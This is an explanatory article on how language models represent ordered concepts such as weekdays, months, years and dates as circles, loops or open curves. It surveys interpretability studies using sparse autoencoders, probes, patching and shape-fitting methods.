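# Circular and Linear Representations of Weekdays, Months and Other Ordered Concepts in Language Models

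## What does it mean for a language model to arrange the weekdays in a circle?

A language model computes long lists of numbers for each word it processes, and each list can be treated as a point in space. In a circular representation, the points for certain related words lie in order around a circle. The best-known example is the weekdays, which here include Saturday and Sunday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekdays in calendar order around one circle and the months around another in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available models. Letters and ages are also ordered, but they form open curves, whose two ends do not meet, as Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

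Research on the weekday circle is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Much of that field has assumed that a model represents each concept along its own direction. The weekday circle has drawn so much attention because it does not fit the simplest form of that assumption.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The models in these studies are transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and then runs these lists through a stack of layers. Most layers have two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on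 each token's numbers separately.

Both parts add their output to the running list at each token and leave the rest of it in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. At any depth it is a plain sum:

residual stream after layer L = embedding + everything that layers 1 to L have added

Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. It is a list of numbers whose length depends on the model, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, so each of its activations is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The individual numbers have no special status, because one could rotate the whole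 space, and rotate the model's weights to match, without changing what the model does. Meaning can instead come from how the points lie relative to one another, in terms of directions, distances and angles.

Which token we examine also matters. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the activation at "Monday" contains nothing about the word after it. Only the last token has access to the whole prompt, and the model makes its prediction from the activation at that token. A model can therefore represent a weekday as a word in the prompt or as the answer it is about to give, and a circle in one case does not guarantee a circle in the other.

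### From activations to a shape

A single activation for "Monday" reflects the rest of the sentence as well as the day, so researchers isolate the day by averaging activations across sentences. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, put each of the seven days into sentence templates such as "On {day}, she missed her train" and averaged the activations for each day. This gave them one point, or centroid, per day.

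Studies differ in what they average. Wurgaft and colleagues build Wednesday's centroid from questions whose correct answer is Wednesday, such as "What is two days after Monday?", so the prompt need not contain the word "Wednesday". David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, take the activation at the last token of the prompt and then subtract the mean of all the centroids. The subtraction removes a large component that a language model's activations share, which would otherwise hide the order of the days. Averaging can also mislead. If half the activations are near Monday and half near Tuesday, their mean falls between the two, where the model may never produce an activation.

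Activations with 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so the next step is usually principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting two of these components gives a two-dimensional view of the activations. Which two show the circle depends on the data, so a plot of the first two can miss it. Engels and colleagues usually saw the circle in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the weekday feature was active. Gupta and colleagues, with prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", also found the weekdays in the second and third, but there the first component mostly tracked the clock time.

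A probe is a more direct tool. It is a simple function, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, that researchers train to recover a known value, such as which day the prompt named. A probe that works on new prompts shows that the activation contains the information, but not whether later layers use it.

Researchers intervene by changing an activation in the middle of a run, letting the remaining layers finish, and comparing the output with the original. In patching, the new value comes from a run on another prompt, and researchers can replace just a chosen part of the activation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for example, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) take the part that encodes the starting month from a run on "six months after October" and put it into a run on "two months after April". If they have found the right part, the answer changes from June to December, which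 is two months after October. In steering, a variant of this method, researchers move the activation along a chosen path and track how the output changes.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption that the circles put under pressure goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Directions in the space seemed to stand for properties such as gender or royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, extended the idea to the activations of neural networks in general. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that the text is a question, say, or that it is about dogs. Each feature has a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each weighted by its strength. In the notation of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How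 Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the activation x for a given text is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength in that text. The sum is sparse, which means that nearly all of the strengths are zero for any one text, since a sentence is about very few of the things a sentence could be about.

Sparsity makes the scheme practical. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs many more features than that, but the space can hold vastly more nearly perpendicular directions. Features on those directions interfere slightly with each other, but the interference stays small when few are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active in any text, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear probe to read every feature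 approximately. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several related claims; *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes "not one hypothesis but a family". For the weekdays, it is useful to follow Engels and colleagues in separating the claim that every concept lies along a single direction from the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of concepts. They reject the first as a general rule and keep the second, but allow some terms in the sum to have two or more dimensions.

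### Seven days on a line and on a circle

Suppose a model placed the weekdays at equal steps along a single direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. Monday and Tuesday would correctly be 1 apart, but Monday and Sunday would be 6 apart, the largest distance on the line, although they are also neighbours in the week. No rearrangement along the line fixes this, because every day has two neighbours in the week and the days at the ends of the line would have only one.

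With two dimensions, the model can place day number k at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). The seven days are then equally spaced on a circle of radius 1.

| Day | k | cos(2πk/7) | sin(2πk/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Tuesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Wednesday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Thursday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Friday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |
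| Sunday | 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The straight-line distance between two days that are d steps apart on the circle is 2 sin(πd/7). That gives 0.87 for one step, 1.56 for two and 1.95 for three, and no two days are more than three steps apart. Sunday and Monday are 0.87 apart, the same as Monday and Tuesday. In a third possible layout, each day has its own direction, perpendicular to the other six. All the distances are then 1.41, so the layout contains no order. Of the three layouts, only the circle represents which days are close in a week that repeats.

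A circular arrangement also makes calendar arithmetic easy, at least in principle. Adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a full circle, which leads from Saturday to Monday without a separate rule for the end of the week. Small networks trained only on this kind of wrap-around addition do form circles and compute with them, so it was natural to suspect that language models do the same.

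In a real model, the circle lies in a plane within the much larger activation space. Two perpendicular directions, u and v, span the plane, and weekday k adds r[cos(2πk/7)·u + sin(2πk/7)·v] to the activation, where r is the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues train their "circular probe" to predict these coordinates, fitting one weighted sum to the cosine and another to the sine. The measured circles are uneven. Perfect spacing would put neighbouring days 51.4 degrees apart, but Gupta and colleagues measured gaps from 44.3 to 59.8 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

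Whether such a circle counts as "linear" depends on which part of the hypothesis one means. The circle is linear in the sense that its plane is flat, a linear probe can read both coordinates, and the weekday's contribution adds to those of other features. But no single direction gives the days in order. Sorting them by the sine column alone, from lowest to highest, gives Friday, Saturday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Monday, Tuesday. A straight path from one day to another also doesn't pass through the days between. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre of the circle, far from Tuesday and Wednesday.

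The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), responded to Engels and colleagues by separating the two senses. In his view, it matters more that features add up and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity than that each feature has one dimension. On a circle of this kind, the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. Each day then has its own ray from the centre, and along that ray it behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. A successful probe for "Tuesday" is therefore no evidence against a circle, because it would work whether Tuesday's direction stood alone or was one of seven in a ring.

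### Four separate questions

"The model arranges the weekdays in a circle" can mean several things, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

The modest reading, which few researchers dispute, is that the points representing the days lie in a circle. David and Fomin test this across all 21 pairs of days by correlating the dissimilarity between the two days' centroids with the number of steps between the days around the week. A perfect ring would score 1. When the prompt states no order, weekdays, months and clock hours score about 0.6 to 0.8.

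A model may arrange the weekdays in a circle without using the circle to answer questions. GPT-2 has the circle, but when Engels and colleagues tested it on 49 weekday sums, it got only 8 right, while picking days at random would get 7 on average. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did better, and Engels and colleagues could change their answers by changing the position on the circle. This result still doesn't show how the models do the sum. Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary base-10 addition, rather than moving around the weekday circle, and then converts the sum back into a day.

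The researcher draws the curve through the seven weekday centroids, so a further question is whether the model represents anything between the days. Olah proposed testing whether a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence that the curve is real. Engels and colleagues reported shifts of this kind. Gupta and colleagues looked for meaning between the days in several ways and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring.

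The order of the weekdays may come from training or from the prompt. A model learns Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday from its training text, but a user can declare that the only valid order begins with Wednesday and then Monday. When David and Fomin gave such instructions to Gemma-31B, an open model from Google, its activations still followed the calendar order at the weekday's own token but followed the prompt's order by the end of the sentence.

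## How were the circles found, and what shows that each is one feature?

In 2023, before the weekday result, Adam Yedidia found that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position in the text form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Those vectors encode where a word is, not what it means. Engels and colleagues were looking for circles that represent concepts, and they wanted a search that needed no list of concepts in advance. They therefore started by defining what counts as a single two-dimensional feature, rather than starting from the weekdays. They needed the definition because one can plot any two unrelated features against each other and call the result two-dimensional.

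### When two dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues do not count a representation as a true multi-dimensional feature just because it spans several dimensions. For example, a model might store the latitude and longitude of every place in a text. The places spread over a plane, but knowing a place's latitude hardly helps predict its longitude, so the plane may hold just two one-dimensional features that occur together. Similarly, if a model has a separate direction for each dog breed, the breeds together span many dimensions, but a mention of a poodle uses only the poodle direction.

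They define a feature f as a function that assigns a list of numbers to certain inputs, and call the feature "active" on those inputs. Some lists come up more often than others in ordinary text, so f has a probability distribution p. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates lets us divide them into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. One is that a and b are statistically independent:

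p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

The other is that the distribution is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

p(a, b) = w · p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) · q(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

Here δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, so only a varies in a share w of cases, and q describes the rest. Latitude and longitude meet the independence condition, and dog breeds meet the mixture condition. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition.

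The definition allows rotations because coordinates can be correlated without forming a single feature. For example, a tilted, elongated cloud of normally distributed points has correlated coordinates, but they become independent once the axes line up with the cloud. No rotation makes the coordinates of a circle independent, because knowing the first always leaves at most two possible values for the second.

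A smooth circle isn't a mixture either, since a straight line crosses it at two points at most, and two points on a continuous curve have zero probability. But read literally, the definition makes seven exact points a mixture, because a line through Monday and Thursday contains two sevenths of the probability. Real activations scatter around those points, and Engels and colleagues accept that real features may not fit their conditions precisely, so they replace the yes-or-no definition with two scores.

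The separability index is the smallest dependence that any rotation leaves between the two groups:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

I(a; b) is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. It is zero if the two are independent, so a high index means the feature is hard to split into independent parts. If the days were equally common and lay at the corners of a regular heptagon, the mutual information would be at least 1.95 bits at every rotation. For real activations, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and keep the lowest estimate.

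The mixture index measures how many points fit into a narrow straight band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε · √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The vector v and the number c set the band's direction and position, and the maximum is taken over all choices of both. The band extends on each side of its centre line by ε times the points' typical distance from that line, where ε is 0.1. A high index suggests a mixture.

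For seven equally common items, the mixture index depends on how the items are laid out. If each item has its own perpendicular direction, six of the seven have a value of zero along any one of those directions, so a band around zero holds 6/7 of the cases, or 86%. If they lie at the corners of a heptagon, no band holds more than two of them, and the index is 2/7, or 29%. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

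### From a dictionary of directions to a circle

To find candidates for these tests, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z), where z = ReLU(Ex)

Here x is the activation, the columns of D are the dictionary directions, and z lists their strengths. The matrix E computes the strengths, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the number of directions used at once. In practice, training replaces this count with a smoother penalty.

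Each dictionary direction is one-dimensional, so the autoencoder needs more than one to represent a circle. Two directions can span the circle's plane, but reconstructing a point then generally takes both, which increases the penalty. With a large enough dictionary, the autoencoder does better by placing many directions around the circle and using only those near the point. Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial points from a single circle. With a dictionary of two directions, the autoencoder used both for every point. With ten, the directions spread around the circle and only some were active for any one point.

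Neighbouring directions on such a ring have high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). Directions on opposite sides of the ring are not similar, but they can still end up in one cluster. Suppose the dictionary has one direction per weekday, evenly spaced. Neighbouring days then have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and days three steps apart have −0.90. If we link only the pairs above 0.5, Monday connects to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on around the week, so all seven directions form one cluster.

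The full search has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's residual stream. For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used existing autoencoders by Joseph Bloom, with about 25,000 dictionary directions at layer 7. For Mistral 7B they trained their own at layers 8, 16 and 24, on more than a billion tokens, with 65,536 directions each.
2. Cluster the dictionary directions by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 they divided the directions into 1,000 clusters with a standard method, spectral clustering. Mistral's dictionary was too large for this, so they linked each direction to its two most similar ones, dropped links below 0.5, and treated every connected set as a cluster. Layer 8 gave roughly 2,700 clusters.
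3. Run activations through the autoencoder and rebuild them from one cluster only, setting all other strengths to zero. This strips out most of what else the sentence is about. Activations that use no direction from the cluster drop out.
4. Find the principal components of the rebuilt activations, then inspect the plots or compute the two indices.

In a test on artificial data, Engels and colleagues placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, trained an autoencoder with 64 directions, and recovered both circles almost exactly. In Mistral, changing the number of links per direction hardly affected the weekday cluster, which appeared over a middle range of similarity thresholds. Below that range all the directions merged into one cluster, and above it each direction formed its own cluster.

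### Three circles in GPT-2 and two in Mistral

Engels and colleagues looked through plots of about 500 of GPT-2's 1,000 clusters and found circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In Mistral, they looked through about 2,000 clusters and found the weekday and month circles again. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday on Mistral's weekday circle, and tokens for "winter" fell between December and January on its month circle. This suggests that the layout reflects when things happen in the week or year, and not just the order of a memorised list of names.

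The first principal component tracked the feature's intensity, which usually left the circle to the second and third. Intensity also set the distance from the centre of the circle, so stronger activations lay on a larger circle further along the first component. Together the circles make a cone. If s is the intensity and θ the angle for the day, a weekday's contribution is roughly

s · (h·a + cos θ·u + sin θ·v)

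where a is the cone's axis, u and v span the plane of the circle, and h sets how steep the cone is. The angle and the intensity might well be independent of each other, but the definition would not count this as a split, since it allows only rotations and shifts and not a change to polar coordinates.

The circle is unlikely to be a product of the autoencoder, even though these plots show activations that the autoencoder rebuilt. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's original activations on weekday questions onto the same plane, and the days again formed a circle. When they changed the position in that plane, the model's answers changed too.

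The two indices give weaker support. For each GPT-2 cluster, Engels and colleagues averaged the indices over up to four planes, each formed by two neighbouring components among the first five. They then ranked the 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M). The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. With a second way of combining the indices, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months came 105th.

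Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three circles by eye, so the ranks show that the indices broadly match human judgement, but not that the indices alone would have been enough to find the circles. Eight other clusters scored above the weekdays on the main ranking, and the top clusters included ones for tokens like "such" and "B", which have no comparable interpretation. The case that the weekdays form one feature therefore depends on the scores, the shape of the plot and the interventions together.

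The definition also depends only on how often activations occur, not on what the model does with them. Engels and colleagues considered a causal definition, under which a subspace counts as a representation if replacing its contents with those from another prompt always produces the other prompt's output. They didn't make this their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search without choosing a task first.

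The researchers were puzzled by how little else they found. In Mistral, no other cluster was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, that most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, that the clustering may have missed some features, or that few exist. The search showed that features of this kind exist, but it did not distinguish between these explanations and so gave little idea of how common they are.

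### "Non-linear" or "multi-dimensional"

In 2024, Engels and colleagues titled the first version of their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Other researchers objected to the word "Linear" because a circle in a flat plane is linear in most senses that matter to the field, though not one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction and changed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They also credit the debate with splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two claims.

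Chris Olah contributed to this debate with a note in one of Anthropic's collections of informal research updates, which the company asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. As far as the plots show, the cone in GPT-2 meets his standard for a linear feature, because scaling a day's contribution changes its intensity but not which day it represents.

The revised hypothesis keeps the sum and changes its terms:

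x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is now an irreducible feature with one or more dimensions, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. This is a stricter form of the old hypothesis. The old version could already describe a circle, because any two-dimensional feature can be written as a sum of two one-dimensional ones, but it gave no reason to treat the two terms as one unit.

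Features with more dimensions take up more of a model's activation space. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in that space, but in their lower bound the exponent shrinks with the square of the largest feature's dimension. Their upper bound is far higher, so larger features could reduce the number that fit by much less than the lower bound suggests. If the lower bound is close to the truth, there is strong pressure on a model to store each concept in as few dimensions as possible.

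Garg and colleagues later drew another distinction within "linear", between the claim that features add up linearly and the claim that a linear probe can read them out. For m features with at most k active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed. A linear readout needs far more when k is large. A model's features could therefore add up linearly without a linear probe being able to read them out. The weekday circle satisfies both claims, so the distinction doesn't affect the argument over the title.

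### How well autoencoders capture a shape

Someone who inspects dictionary directions one at a time may see a detector for Monday and another for Tuesday without noticing that the weekdays lie on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how often this happens. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle, that runs through the activations for related concept values.

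They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent such a shape. The table applies them to a circle.

| Regime | Directions used for the circle | Active for any one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Two, which span the plane | The same two throughout |
| Shattering | Many, each for its own stretch | One or very few |
| Dilution | Many, with overlapping stretches | Several at once |

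The autoencoder can capture a circle with two directions only if it also shifts the circle, because the directions' strengths cannot be negative. It can reconstruct the activations accurately in all three regimes, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one has occurred.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose structure they knew. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, such as circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed the resulting 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from four of the manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained autoencoders with 512 dictionary directions, varying how many could be active at once from 3 to 25.

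To measure capture, they repeatedly picked the direction that explained the most remaining variation in a manifold. They then checked whether they could rebuild the manifold from as many directions as its subspace has dimensions. Capture was best with about four active directions. With fewer, the autoencoder used the same directions for unrelated shapes, and with more, it spread each shape over redundant directions.

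They then trained autoencoders of five common designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. The dictionaries were 8 or 16 times the size of the activation, with 64, 128 or 256 active directions in most designs. They analysed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. The concepts included weekdays, colours, temperatures, ages and years. For weekdays, they used 420 prompts of the form "It's {time} on {day}".

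None of the autoencoder designs captured the shapes compactly. On average, adding more directions kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions a shape occupies, which is the pattern of dilution. Individual directions responded most strongly to particular weekdays, and the boundaries between their regions depended on the type of autoencoder.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the dictionaries of different autoencoders. The individual directions matched poorly, but the coordinates they jointly gave to points on a known manifold matched well. A "Tuesday" direction may therefore depend on which autoencoder one trains, while the arrangement of the days is much more stable. This is evidence for treating the whole shape as one feature.

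The same study describes a problem with the clustering method of Engels and colleagues. Under perfect capture, the two directions that span a circle may be nearly perpendicular, so clustering by cosine similarity would separate them. Under shattering, the directions for different stretches of the circle may also be dissimilar. Cosine clustering works best between these two cases, when many directions lie close enough together to form a chain.

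Bhalla and colleagues therefore group directions by when they are active and not by where they point. They record each direction i as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, a standard model from physics for interacting binary variables:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of directions. The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between i and j after controlling for all the other directions. J is positive for directions that are active together and negative for directions that exclude each other. Captured shapes give mostly positive links, shattered shapes mostly negative ones, and diluted shapes a mixture. Strong links of either sign are evidence that two directions belong to the same shape.

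They took the top three directions for each of three concepts (weekdays, colours and temperature) and tested which similarity measures would sort the nine directions into the right groups. The Ising links did this clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one direction is active when another is, but cosine similarity failed. When they ran the Ising method without labels, it found clusters for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a new one for imprecision and measurement error in scientific writing.

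The test used only nine directions from one layer of one model, and it doesn't invalidate the discoveries in GPT-2 and Mistral, where cosine clustering did find the weekdays. But it may explain why Engels and colleagues found so few other shapes. If an autoencoder spreads most concepts over dissimilar directions, their method would not have grouped those directions into one cluster. They had suggested combining cosine similarity with a measure of how often two directions are active together. Bhalla and colleagues do not regard their own method as a full solution, since it depends on how cleanly the autoencoder has divided up the shape.

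### Learning the shape from labels

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) starts from a chosen concept instead of using an autoencoder. The method needs activations labelled with the concept's values, such as activations for song names labelled with release years. It therefore can't discover which concepts have a shape, but it can learn a given concept's shape without anyone specifying that shape in advance.

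Modell assumes that an activation is the sum of a part that depends on the concept value z and a part that depends on everything else in the text. The first part has the form

φ(z) = f₁(z)·u₁ + f₂(z)·u₂ + … + f_d(z)·u_d

where each fₖ is a function of the concept value and each uₖ is a direction. A probe normally has a fixed target, such as the year itself. Modell's probe learns the target function f and the weights w and b together, by minimising the squared error

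Σ ( f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b )²

over the labelled examples. Penalties on large weights and on functions that bend too much prevent overfitting. Each function must also have a mean of zero and a fixed variance, since otherwise a constant function would give a perfect but useless fit. The probe then looks for the next best function that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In a second stage, an ordinary regression of the activations on each function gives its direction uₖ.

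If a model placed the weekdays evenly on a circle, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine of the day's angle, up to a rotation. Engels and colleagues' circular probe has the cosine and sine built in, so it can measure only how well a circle fits. Modell's probe could also reveal an uneven loop or an open curve.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B using release dates and places, not weekdays. He used 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States, and held out half of each set for testing. At the middle layer, the function of time that the activations predicted best was close to the release year itself, which earlier linear probes had already found. The probe also found other functions that the activations predict linearly. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, five functions of time roughly separated the decades,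 and many of the 32 functions of location picked out single states. When Modell added points from the learned time curve to the activations, the model's answers about release dates moved towards the chosen year, though the effect largely disappeared in the later layers.

The curves for time and space bend through more dimensions than a single plane shows, so a search for two-dimensional features could easily overlook them. These results favour that explanation for the missing shapes. They also suggest that a circle in two components may be only part of how a model represents the weekdays.

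Applying the probe to weekdays would bring its own problems. Modell estimates that the probe may need tens of thousands of examples for a large model, or a preliminary reduction in dimensions. Sentences that mention weekdays are easy to collect, but they would fix the curve at only seven points. The penalty on bending would determine its shape between those points, so a smooth loop would not be evidence that the model represents anything between the days. The method also assumes that the concept value is independent of the rest of the text. If sentences about Sunday mention church more often than sentences about Tuesday do, the model's representation of church would affect Sunday's position on the curve.

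## Which ordered concepts form closed loops, and which form lines or open curves?

Engels and colleagues described GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century as a circle, like those of the weekdays and the months. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same activations in three dimensions instead of two. In their plot, the years form an open curve from 1900 to 1999 that bends through all three dimensions.

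To check the order, they linked each year to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through these links from 1900 to every other year. The rank correlation between route length and date was over 0.99. On a closed loop, the routes would get longer until about the middle of the century and then get shorter, so this is strong evidence for an open curve.

A loop and an open curve differ in topology, so no stretching or bending turns one into the other. A circle and a bent loop of wire have the same topology but different distances and angles. Showing that a concept forms a loop therefore takes less evidence than showing that it forms a circle.

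### How a concept's shape carries over

Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For years x and y, the distance is |x − y|. For days of the year, it is the smaller of |x − y| and 365 − |x − y|, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart. They also scale every representation to length one, which removes its intensity and leaves only its direction.

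Their first hypothesis is that each value of a concept has its own direction, and that small changes in the value produce small changes in the direction. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the representation must have the same topology as the concept. A range of years then gives a curve with two ends, the cycle of the year gives a loop, and a rectangular region of a map gives a sheet.

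The theory predicts a loop for the weekdays only if the concept is the continuous cycle of the week, with the seven days as samples from it. If the concept is just the set of seven names, any seven distinct points have the same topology, so this result does not imply a loop.

A further hypothesis links distances. For nearby values z and z′ at distance d, the cosine similarity of their directions φ(z) and φ(z′) is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that falls as d grows from zero. Since the directions have length one and g(0) = 1, the squared straight-line distance between them is

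‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d²

A small step d in the concept is therefore a step of length √(−2g′(0)) · d in the representation. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem of Modell and colleagues:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) · length in the concept

Cosine similarity only has to track the distance between two values of a concept when those values are close together. Over longer ranges, the curve can bend so much that straight-line distance is misleading, but distance along the curve stays proportional to distance in the concept.

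Modell and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 years, the days of the year and English colour names. For the days and colours, they used an OpenAI text embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Both sets formed bent loops, with the colours in colour-wheel order. For the days of the year, the correlation between distance along the curve and distance in the calendar was 0.97, but the colours gave only weak support.

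The years failed the test at first because recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced the calendar year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the logarithm after the plain scale failed on the same data, so it describes GPT-2's years well but has not yet been confirmed by an independent test.

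The results for days and colours have a different weakness. They hold only after projection onto the first few principal components, and the discarded components also had clear structure. The routes through nearest neighbours can take false shortcuts, which researchers often have to remove by hand.

### Testing a shape against its rivals

A good fit to a circle means little if a line or a semicircle fits equally well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method, SMDS for short, that scores several candidate shapes on the same activations:

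1. Give each prompt a label y, such as the day of the year on a scale from 0 to 1, and choose a formula for the ideal distance dᵢⱼ between any two labels. The formula defines the shape.
2. Use classical multi-dimensional scaling to find points with these distances. This means centring the rows and columns of the table of squared distances, multiplying it by −½, and taking its leading eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, as coordinates. Tiblias and colleagues kept three.
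3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to these ideal points by regression.
4. Apply W to prompts left out of the fit and compute the stress S, which measures how far the distances are from the ideal:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

The reported score is −log S, so higher is better. Each prompt described three people in sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The label was the correct person's date. Other prompts used times of day, or events of the twentieth century such as the election of a pope.

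The table gives the scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 500 random resamples of the data. δ is the difference between two labels, and λ is the difference between their logarithms.

| Candidate shape | Ideal distance | Dates | Times of day | Events, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.91 |
| Logarithmic line | λ | 1.31 | 0.68 | 1.85 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2.04 | 1.08 | 2.07 |
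| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πλ/2) | 1.88 | 0.96 | 2.01 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2.21 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Discrete circle | steps the shorter way round | 2.03 | 1.18 | 1.88 |
| Clusters | 0 if equal, otherwise 1 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

For dates, a circle fit best in all seven models that Tiblias and colleagues tested with resampling, but often by a small margin. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical error was about 33% of the typical distance for the circle and 36% for the semicircle, even though the semicircle puts 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends.

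The scores are so close partly because SMDS fits a new linear map for each candidate shape. Activations that bend through many dimensions can look like a circle in one projection and a semicircle in another. A high score for the circle shows that some projection looks circular, but not that the whole arrangement is a circle. Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once.

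As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels. For dates, the circle's score fell from 2.93 to 0.86 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 1.93 to 1.00 in Llama 3.2 3B. For times of day, it fell only from 1.04 to 0.98 in Qwen and from 1.21 to 0.99 in Llama. At the end of the time-of-day prompts, the circle fit best of the seven candidates, but all seven fit poorly. Qwen did have a clear circle at the token for the time. Each prompt contained two times, and they suspect that the two representations interfere later in the sentence.

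The shape also depends on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in spring, the same dates formed four clusters at the last token, one for each season. At the date token, which comes before the question, they still formed a circle.

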